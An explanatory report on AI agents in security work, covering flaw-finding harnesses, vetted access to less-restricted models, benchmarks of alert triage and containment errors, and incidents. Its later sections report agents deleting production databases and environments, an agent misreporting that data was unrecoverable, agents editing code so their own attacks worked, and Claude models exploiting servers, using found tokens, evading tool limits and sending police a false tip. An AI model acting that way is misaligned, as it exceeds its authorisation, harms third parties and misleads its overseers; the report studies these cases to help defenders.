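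To fix a flaw, the model writes a test that fails on the existing code and then changes the code until the test passes. The guide suggests four checks, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. The patched program builds and passes the new test.
2. The original proof of concept no longer works.
3. The older tests still pass.
4. A fresh agent attacks the patched code and finds no way around the fix.

Patches still go wrong. One team found that patches tended to be so restrictive that they blocked connections the service needed. Anthropic wants a person to take responsibility for every patch, which takes time. By 22 May 2026, the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of only 97 that had been patched.

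### A specification without code

In May 2026 Cisco released the Foundry Security Spec, which describes a system for finding security flaws but includes none of its code. Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation* explains that the company's internal versions depend on its own model gateway, issue tracker and private cloud, so they would run only in Cisco's environment. Cisco expects other teams to have a coding agent build a version for their own systems from the specification.

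The specification has eight core roles: Orchestrator, Indexer, Cartographer, Detector, Triager, Validator, Coverage-Guide and Reporter. The Coverage-Guide presumably tracks what has not been searched yet. There are also five extension roles and about 130 requirements, each with a reason attached. A separate "constitution" sets out eleven principles that the builder must never break. Each principle comes from a failure in one of Cisco's own systems, and the text explains that failure so that an engineer tempted to weaken the rule can see what might go wrong.

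Foundry is stricter than Anthropic's guide about when to stop searching. Anthropic leaves that to the team's judgement, based on how many new flaws each run finds and how much risk the team accepts. In Foundry, the search can stop only when it has reached a minimum coverage set by the operator and further searching yields too little for its cost. The coverage requirement is useful because several empty searches in a row could just mean that the agents keep returning to the same places.

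Cisco's Detector applies a fixed set of rules, from an open project called CodeGuard, to every function in the program. Other agents explore freely to look for flaws that no rule describes. When they confirm one, it becomes the basis for a new rule, which the next scan applies everywhere. Developers can load the same rules into their coding assistants to avoid repeating the flaw.

Nobody can test a specification the way they test a program. Two teams could meet the same requirements with agents of very different quality, and a coding agent that builds the system can add its own mistakes. Someone has to check the result against about 130 requirements, which is a lot of work for a small team.

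Teams that would rather start from code can use VVAH, an open-source harness from the payments company Visa that finds and fixes flaws and validates the results (ndurner, 2026). Vercel's deepsec and Hadrian's OpenHack are two other options.

### One harness, 128 repositories

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs a harness of this kind on its own software. Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas explain in *Build your own vulnerability harness* that it began as about 450 lines of instructions for a single agent session. One run found only about half of the bugs that several runs would find, and mostly the simpler ones. After an hour the context filled up and the model lost track of flaws it had already found. A crash meant starting again. The session also couldn't trace how code in one repository (the store of a project's code) depended on code in another.

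Cloudflare took about six weeks to turn these instructions into a system that covered 128 repositories. Its stages resemble Anthropic's steps and Cisco's roles, but the three companies divide the work differently. The table matches Cisco's roles by name.

| Job | Anthropic | Cisco | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the program and its likely attackers | Threat model | Indexer, Cartographer | Recon |
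| Look for flaws | Discovery | Detector | Hunt |
| Try to disprove findings | Verification | Validator | Validate |
| Return to neglected areas | Repeated runs | Coverage-Guide | Gapfill |
| Merge duplicates and rank | Triage | Triager | Dedup, Judgment |
| Write the fix | Patching | No core role | Fixing |

Every stage of the discovery system saves its work in one database, so a crash loses only the task in progress. Each agent has a narrow job and uses less than a quarter of its context window. Jones and colleagues also warn that a failed search can look exactly like clean code. The model provider sometimes returned an error message as ordinary text in a successful response, and the harness could then record an empty search as a finished one. The harness now reruns any search that ends without findings.

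Cloudflare's engineers connected Semgrep, a scanner that looks for known patterns in code, but the hunting agents did not use it once in a month. Anthropic's guide recommends offering such scanners, and trying them takes little effort, but a team should check whether its agents use them. At Cloudflare, the biggest improvement in quality came from a sandbox where the agents could compile pieces of a program and crash them. The agents can also add missing tools to a "wishlist", and they have done so 25,472 times. One request was for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system, to confirm an attack.

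The checks on findings are strict because the agents produced some very bad ones, such as flaws an agent had created itself by editing the source code until its attack worked. The harness now requires every agent to state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses before it can file a finding. The proof must run as a test against the original code. Plain code confirms that the cited files exist, and an agent that cannot file findings of its own tries to disprove the claim. Findings that pass go to a second system, which runs on a different model and checks, among other things, whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production.

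Cloudflare published figures for the whole process up to June 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the harness | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| Total after adding another harness's findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low risk or filed against the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

These numbers measure how much work the checks save people, but not how many flaws the harness missed. Jones and colleagues decline to estimate that because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, and new runs keep finding more.

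A typical repository of 30,000 lines yields about 100 findings in three to four hours. The system reduces them to about 80 distinct bugs and drafts a fix for each, and the whole process takes roughly 14 hours. A person must review every fix before it enters the product. Fixes for the ten or so most serious bugs reach production in five days and the others over 15 to 20 days, so most of the delay now comes after the agents have finished.

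The Hunt stage accounts for almost all of the computing cost. Each extra Gapfill pass costs about half as much as the original search, and a cap on tasks keeps any one repository from using up the budget. Cloudflare scans its code periodically because a full scan is too slow to run on every change. It advises other teams to start with Recon, Hunt, Validate and a database, and to add another stage only when its absence is slowing them down.

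### How much does the choice of model matter?

Niels Provos, a security engineer who has worked at Google and Stripe, thinks the harness matters more than access to the most advanced model. On the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes a harness in which a coordinating agent decides which agent to run next. It reads only a journal of what the other agents have tried, never the target's code. With ordinary commercial models and GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), the harness found unreported flaws in widely used open-source software, including one that had been there for eighteen years.

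Provos also reproduced a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. This is weaker evidence because Provos already knew which file to search, which makes a flaw much easier to find. He had committed the faulty code himself in 1998, and he pointed the harness at it and steered the model by hand to get a working proof.

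Cloudflare's experience suggests that the model still matters. In an earlier post that ndurner quotes, the company reported that other models run in the same harness found interesting bugs but failed to combine several minor ones into a serious attack, as Mythos Preview could. Different models also found different shares of the bugs. These comparisons date from the first half of 2026, and newer models have since appeared, so it makes sense to build a harness that can switch models.

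Price affects the choice of model. One of Provos's investigations cost about $30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $150 with the stronger Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 was much cheaper per token but used 27 million tokens per run instead of about 10 million, so a run cost about as much as with Sonnet. A smaller open model, a version of Qwen 3.5, could not run the workflow.

### Refusals and vetted access

Security teams need a capable model that won't refuse their work. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in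 hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company.

Many other defenders were having similar trouble, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Providers respond by vetting customers and relaxing the safeguards for those who pass. Anthropic screens requests in real time for dangerous hacking work, and Yan points professionals whose legitimate work triggers these checks to Anthropic's free Cyber Verification Program.

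OpenAI has a more elaborate system called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as incident response, malware analysis and code review, while Red is for advanced security testing and research. These were the rules at the end of November 2026:

| OpenAI model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
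| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A team with only Blue therefore has to choose between OpenAI's newest models and fewer refusals. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists hardware security keys and identity verification among the things they should check. The relaxed setting is off by default, even after approval. Someone has to enable it for the right project or users, and then for the request itself. A harness that leaves out the setting could keep getting refusals after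 the team has been approved.

Blue may also help less than its name suggests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports a test with requests for advanced work such as bypassing logins and chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Axios says Blue removes the system-level guardrails around the model, so most of the remaining refusals probably come from the model's training. The test covered offensive techniques, so Blue might make a bigger difference to someone reading attack logs.

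Ordinary Daybreak approval covers only internal work, so a company cannot build the relaxed models into a product for its customers. Security firms can do this through a partner arrangement. For example, Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues announced in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that Cloudflare uses GPT-5.6 Cyber to examine code for customers who authorise it.

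The argument for restricting access is that criminals could exploit software flaws with the same model that owners use to prove them. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for wide release and in April 2026 gave it to only about 40 organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to give more defenders access after verifying them.

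Provos objects that well-resourced attackers can use open-weight models without any such limits, so refusals mostly hinder honest researchers. He points out that security tools such as Metasploit and nmap caused the same argument years ago, and defenders got to keep them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add that closed tools unfairly favour rich companies and governments. But Provos accepts that the providers are weighing a real risk, and the comparison with older tools is limited. Nmap finds open network services, and its user has to do the rest, whereas an agent can carry out much of the attack. Restrictions can still stop unskilled attackers, even if they do little against a foreign intelligence service.

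Refusals are hardest to defend in a case like Hugging Face's, where the attack had already happened and explaining its logs to the victim would have helped other attackers very little. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Better recognition of legitimate defenders would have solved its problem without lifting the safeguards for everybody. A model's built-in safeguards can also be inconsistent. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview might refuse a legitimate task in one context and accept it in another, which makes it hard to rely on in an emergency.

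Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. Following this advice is expensive for a small team, since the small model Provos tried could not run his workflow. Such a team can at least apply for vetted access early and test whether its agent's model will read logs from an old attack with the real commands left in.

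## How often is a security agent right, and how can it be tested before it acts?

A security agent can dismiss a real attack or mistake a harmless event for one, and false alarms become much more serious once the agent can disable accounts. In the best replay tests of 2026, agents caught about 97% of attacks. But if only one alert in a hundred were real, and these agents contained everything they flagged, most of their containments would be mistakes.

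### Tests of investigation

The first benchmarks for investigating agents tested whether a model could find facts in logs. For *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Microsoft and universities staged eight attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of its logs. Each of the 589 test questions starts from an alert, and the agent must follow a chain of related records to find the answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one can earn partial credit if it includes facts from earlier in the chain. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, about twice GPT-4o's score.

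Newer models have done well on a similar test. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used an old public contest from the software company Splunk, with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. Doubling the budget of a weaker model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, so choosing good searches seems to matter more than running many. The scores are probably too high, though. Some models could answer many of the questions without searching the logs, presumably because the answers were in their training data.

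In both tests the agent only has to answer questions. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* instead tests the decision a SOC needs, which is whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it to a person. Researchers from Virginia Tech, North Carolina State University and Google replayed four days of recorded activity through a log store and gave agents, one at a time, 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The agent had to search for evidence before deciding. The researchers tried five common agent designs with GPT-4.1, and every one missed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

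One reason was that the agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. In a design called ReAct, the model chooses each search after seeing the result of the last one. The ReAct agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned records. Making an agent review its own work didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

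The researchers then built their own system, AIDA. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the alert is harmless or if the search was thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, raised 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless ones, and cost about 11 cents per alert. On a smaller sample, the first agent did nearly as well alone, so the rules about evidence may matter more than the debate.

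This is a big improvement, but the sample was too easy to show how well AIDA would do elsewhere. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. AIDA also did well in a second scenario with more varied attacks, missing one attack alert and raising two false alarms, but that sample had only 20 attack alerts.

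In *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), Amazon tested its own agent on 794 cases derived from 129 patterns in real incidents. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks but raised false alarms on 85 of the 319 harmless cases, or 27%. Amazon estimates that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. That estimate comes from everyday operations, not from the same cases, so the comparison is rough. In the real attacks, the agent found 41.9% of the facts that engineers expected a good investigation to add to the alert, so it was often right without a full investigation.

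*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models explained real attacks quite accurately but also flagged a lot of harmless activity, especially when it involved odd names or large volumes, so a good explanation doesn't guarantee a low false alarm rate.

### Why most containments can be wrong

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real attacks. It catches 95% of the attacks and mistakes 1% of the harmless alerts for attacks. If it contains everything it judges to be an attack, it makes 95 correct containments and 99 wrong ones (1% of the 9,900 harmless alerts), so 51% of its containments are mistakes. If it misjudged only 0.1% of the harmless alerts, it would make about 10 wrong containments, or 9% of the total.

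In general, let p be the share of alerts that are real attacks, d the share of attacks the agent catches, and f the share of harmless alerts it wrongly condemns. Then:

```
                                      f × (1 − p)
share of containments that are wrong = -----------------------
                                      f × (1 − p)  +  d × p
```

When attacks are rare, most containments are right only if f is below roughly d × p, which is just under 1% in the example. Mistakes are uncommon only if f is much smaller than that. Catching more attacks barely helps. Even if the agent in the example caught all 100 attacks, half of its containments would still be mistakes.

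The formula also shows why a team can't assume a benchmark's results will hold in its own SOC. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in AIDA's main test and 60% of the cases in Amazon's. The table shows what would happen if the same agents contained everything they flagged, with the same error rates, on a queue where 1% of alerts were real.

| Agent | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts condemned | Wrong containments at the test's mix | Wrong containments if 1% are real |
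|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 96.9% | 1.2% | 5% | 55% |
| Amazon's agent | 97.1% | 26.6% | 16% | 96% |

The agent didn't have this power in either test. A false alarm in triage takes some of an analyst's time, and Amazon's agent may well be worth using there despite that. Even the 51% in the example could be acceptable for a mild action. It might be reasonable to end the sessions of 99 innocent employees to stop 95 intruders, but probably not to isolate 99 healthy servers.

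The formula gives a long-run average, which stays the same when errors are correlated, but correlated errors arrive in clusters. An agent might go months without a wrong containment, then misread an update to the company's remote access software and lock out 99 people in one morning.

A second agent is also a weaker check when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two agents each wrongly flag 1% of harmless alerts as attacks, and containment requires both to agree. If their errors were independent, they would make about one wrong containment in 9,900 harmless alerts. If the second agent repeated half of the first one's false alarms, they would make about 50 wrong containments, and roughly a third of all containments would still be wrong. Agents built on the same model do share mistakes. In the test with GPT-4.1, all five designs missed the same 26 attack alerts, whereas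 independent errors would have produced only about nine such cases.

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models defend a simulated company in 40 runs each. The models could contain threats by isolating computers, blocking domains and resetting accounts. Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but the share of runs with at least one wrong containment ranged from 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 usually made its first containment around step 4 of 15, while Sonnet waited until about step 11. Depending on the model, agents made 46–63% of containments before fetching trustworthy evidence about the target.

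These models are about a year old, and Barnes planted misleading text in the evidence, so the rates may not apply to a current agent on ordinary alerts. Every run also included a real attack, so the test can't show how often an agent would contain something when there was no attack.

### Do analysts catch the agent's mistakes?

Microsoft tested its phishing agent in a randomised trial, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 professional analysts each received 25 reported emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group worked without the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced errors by swapping some verdicts and writing plausible reasons for the false ones.

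When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, analysts who saw its verdict agreed 54% of the time. The control group also called 48% of those emails malicious, so the agent may not have influenced these decisions much. Even so, human review would have stopped only about half of the agent's false alarms.

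Microsoft reports that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent as without it. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never open the emails it labels harmless. Skipping those emails accounts for 83% of the gain. If malicious emails were more common, the agent caught only 80% of them, and only 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious, the figure would fall to 3.1.

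Other vendor-backed trials also found large gains but left out the errors that matter most here. In Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), administrators who used an agent to manage sign-in policies were 48% more accurate and 43% faster, but the trial did not measure whether they relied on it too much. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested a Dropzone AI product in simulated investigations and found that analysts were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study covered only escalated alerts, where a person needs to confirm a malicious finding. It therefore provides little evidence about the many harmless alerts that come before escalation.

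The university SOC study is independent of any vendor. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their agent saved its heaviest users 30–50% of the time per ticket, but they had to compare measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work takes. The study is also a poor test of accuracy because the analysts read the agent's report before deciding, so they may have agreed with it because it persuaded them, whether or not it was right.

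### Agents against human testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten paid professionals with several AI agents at finding weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. Nine of the 11 weaknesses it reported were real, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

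The version of ARTEMIS that came second in the study cost $59 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The study's summary gives a cost of $18 an hour for some versions, but the $18 version came seventh, and five of its 11 reports were wrong.

Some of the mistakes were elementary. ARTEMIS reported that default passwords had worked because the server returned a success code, but the server had just sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load the page.

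No agent left the authorised scope, but a researcher watched every session and could stop it, and the university's IT staff monitored the network, so the result can't show what an unsupervised agent would do. The IT staff also let through actions they would normally have blocked, which made the attack easier for everyone.

Agents have improved since. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, a general-purpose model has completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. But finding more flaws doesn't make a tester better at staying within scope. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 testers by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Each tester had eight hours on an identical practice network.

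| | Without AI (20 people) | With AI (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding on the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Runs that went out of scope | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 8 | 505 | 73 |

Four people made most of the 505 out-of-scope actions, but such actions were still much more common with AI after Yu and colleagues excluded those four and their partners. A team that counted only findings would have concluded that AI was a clear improvement, although the best individual score came from someone working without it.

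Agents that examine code also raise many false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight models on source code and found high false positive rates. It concludes that ordinary code has to confirm the models' findings. This fits Anthropic's experience that false positives almost disappear when an agent must build a working proof.

### Why a CyberGym score doesn't transfer to accounts

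CyberGym also requires a working proof, which makes it a good benchmark for finding flaws. Microsoft's system scored 96%, 12 points above Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft built an agentic security system* (2026). But the tasks use known vulnerabilities, so there is always a flaw to find, and an agent would lose nothing by suspecting every program. The scores therefore don't measure how often an agent raises false alarms, which matters when it monitors employees, because an agent that suspected all of them would be useless.

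Failed attempts also do little harm when an agent is looking for an input that crashes a program, because it can try dozens in a sandbox. Wrongly disabling an account even once locks somebody out. A crash also proves that the input worked, but there is often no such proof that a password has been stolen. Three of the attack alerts replayed to AIDA had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number. The agent would have needed other evidence to tell them apart, and sometimes there may not be any.

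UNU's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* similarly points out that Microsoft's score doesn't show that the system can avoid false positives or safely change a live environment. Results from Kassianik and colleagues support this caution. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the capture-the-flag exercises in the Cybench benchmark but earned only 81.0% of the points in Splunk's investigation contest. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% of the exercises but earned 93.9% of the points, so a team that chose between the two by hacking skill would have picked the worse investigator.

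### Replaying past incidents

A team that builds its own agent can start by testing it on past incidents with known outcomes. For each incident, the team restores the logs as they stood when the alert arrived, gives the agent the alert and its usual search tools, and compares the agent's verdict with the known outcome. The agent must not see the closed ticket or any later notes, because they would reveal the answer. The team should also set some incidents aside while it adjusts the agent's instructions, and use those for the final test.

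Harmless alerts need as much care in testing as attacks do. In one sample in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 30 harmless alerts. An agent that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless alerts as attacks would still match that result about one time in five. To be 95% confident that this error rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 harmless alerts with no mistakes. The alerts also need to be varied, since 3,000 copies of the same mail login would show little more than one copy would.

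Replay can't include attacks that nobody noticed. Worse, the team may have filed some attacks as harmless, and the test will then count an agent's correct detection as an error. Recorded logs also don't react to the agent's actions, a weakness replay shares with Intezer's Dry Run. For incidents from public datasets, the team should first run the model without tools, as Kassianik and colleagues did, to check whether it can answer from its training alone.

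### Running the agent without power to act

The next test uses live alerts. The agent gets read-only tools and records each containment it would have made, while the analysts handle the same alerts as usual. This tests how well the agent handles current software, missing logs and the organisation's real mix of alerts. The analysts should not see the agent's verdict until they have recorded their own. Bono's trial suggests that they will otherwise miss some of the attacks the agent misses, making the agent look more accurate than it is.

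Amazon estimates that even independent analysts miss 10–15% of attacks, so the team should recheck every alert on which the agent and the analyst disagreed, and a sample of those both dismissed. A quiet month may include too few attacks to measure how well the agent detects them. Because the agent changes nothing during the test, the test also can't show the side effects of its actions, such as stopping the payroll system by disabling an account.

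### Staging attacks and counting costly errors

A team can stage its own attacks to get enough for testing. It might sign in to a test account from an unfamiliar address, create a forwarding rule and see whether the agent finds both. Amazon built copies of customers' cloud environments and attacked them from a separate account, so that the logs looked like those of a real intrusion. It also staged routine administration and other harmless activity that resembled an attack, which a team needs to measure false alarms.

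Staged attacks use methods the team already knows. An agent that catches all of them may still miss a new method or an intruder who spreads an attack over weeks. If the agent can act during the exercise, the team also has to make sure the agent doesn't mistake a real system for part of the test.

In all these tests, the team should count serious errors separately, because a combined score can hide them. In Barnes's results, DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest score of the four models, although 65% of its runs included a wrong containment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score but the fewest such runs. The scoring rewarded correct actions and capped the penalties for wrong ones, so an agent could score well by containing almost everything.

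A more useful record would list missed attacks, wrong containments of ordinary accounts, wrong containments of critical systems, and actions outside the scope. The team could then set a limit for each. But the worst errors are also the rarest, which weakens this approach. A test with no wrong containments of a critical server may have included only five decisions about such servers.

### Testing again after every change

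Test results apply only to the version of the agent that the team tested. When the researchers ran AIDA's instructions on other models, Gemma4 31B caught every attack in the sample, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attacks. The much smaller Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1. A team that switches to a lower-priced model could end up with an agent that misses more attacks or raises more false alarms.

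A team should rerun its tests after any change to the model or instructions, and preferably after changes to the tools or log formats. It should run each case several times, because the same agent can reach different verdicts on the same alert. Begimher and colleagues averaged ten runs and still found that results varied by one to three percentage points. If an agent wrongly classifies 1% of harmless alerts as malicious, a rise of one percentage point could double its wrong containments.

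Retesting on the same cases becomes less informative, because people adjust the agent's instructions until those cases pass. The team can slow this down by adding recent incidents to the test set, including the agent's own mistakes, and by hiding some cases from whoever writes the instructions.

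## What harm have agents done to production systems during ordinary work?

Agents doing routine work have deleted live databases, interrupted a cloud service and sent the police a false tip about a murder. The agents in the best-documented cases were coding assistants and models that Anthropic was testing or using for research, and none came from a security team. But like security agents, they ran a model in a loop with tools, and several could change or delete live data, so they are a reasonable guide to what might go wrong when a security agent has similar access.

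### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds applications from plain-language requests, deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

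The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, since the agent could still change the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the service would automatically separate development databases from production databases.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data with a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to Jack Vanlightly's software blog. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The lasting damage was therefore small, but a more trusting user might have given up on recoverable data. After an agent makes a mistake, a team should get recovery advice from the documentation or the supplier, not from that agent.

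Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, and The Stack was sceptical about some of them. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly made up data and test results.

### Kiro: an outage with two explanations

Amazon disputes the cause of an outage in mid-December 2025 at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, reported that customers could not use one system for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the servers and settings that a service runs on). Customers of a live system have to wait while its environment is rebuilt, though rebuilding can be a good way to repair a test system.

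Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters but called it minor. It said publicly that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* places the region in mainland China. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro requests authorisation before every action unless users change that setting.

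These accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. According to Gizmodo, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which is not a denial that Kiro made the change. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose deletion over a smaller repair. Gizmodo responds that although a person could have made the same error, an AI agent made it in this case. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so presumably one engineer could previously give an agent that access without a colleague checking.

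The newspaper's sources also described a second outage. The Decoder reports that it involved another Amazon assistant, Q Developer, and that a senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Outsiders can't determine which account is right because Amazon's postmortem is internal.

### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete a business's records

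On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway did not limit tokens to particular operations or environments. The agent sent one deletion request, Railway's system carried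 it out without asking for confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

The volume held the live database and its own backups, so both disappeared, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

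Railway eventually recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that customers now had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its API, as they already did for deletions made on its website.

Crane blames Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules and Railway for its tokens, backups and lack of a confirmation step. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that he puts more weight on these surrounding systems than on the model's decision. A Railway support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, gives his view some support. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API eleven days earlier, and an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Nothing in the thread suggests an AI agent was involved. Still, a human developer who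 had to borrow an unrelated token to finish a small repair would probably have stopped to ask somebody.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards and models can write plausible reasons for almost anything. The agent also said it had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, which does fit the known facts.

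The rule the agent quoted is also narrower than Crane's account implies. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, not a git command. A sensible employee would apply the same caution to both, but a team can't count on a model to do so.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

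Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models acting on other organisations' systems in ways nobody had asked for. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories: exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shortening services to get around limits in the web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

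Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives details of several cases:

| Model | Situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Was doing a scientific analysis with a tool hosted by a university, but could not connect to it | Discovered that one of the university's scripts would hand over any file on request, read that script's source code and exploited a weakness there to run commands on the server |
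| Claude Mythos 5 | Was working with a local government's property map | Read the map's settings file, found working access tokens and queried the server behind the map directly |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and needed data that a state agency charges for | Took an access token from the agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying |
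| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages | Sent a false tip to the police |

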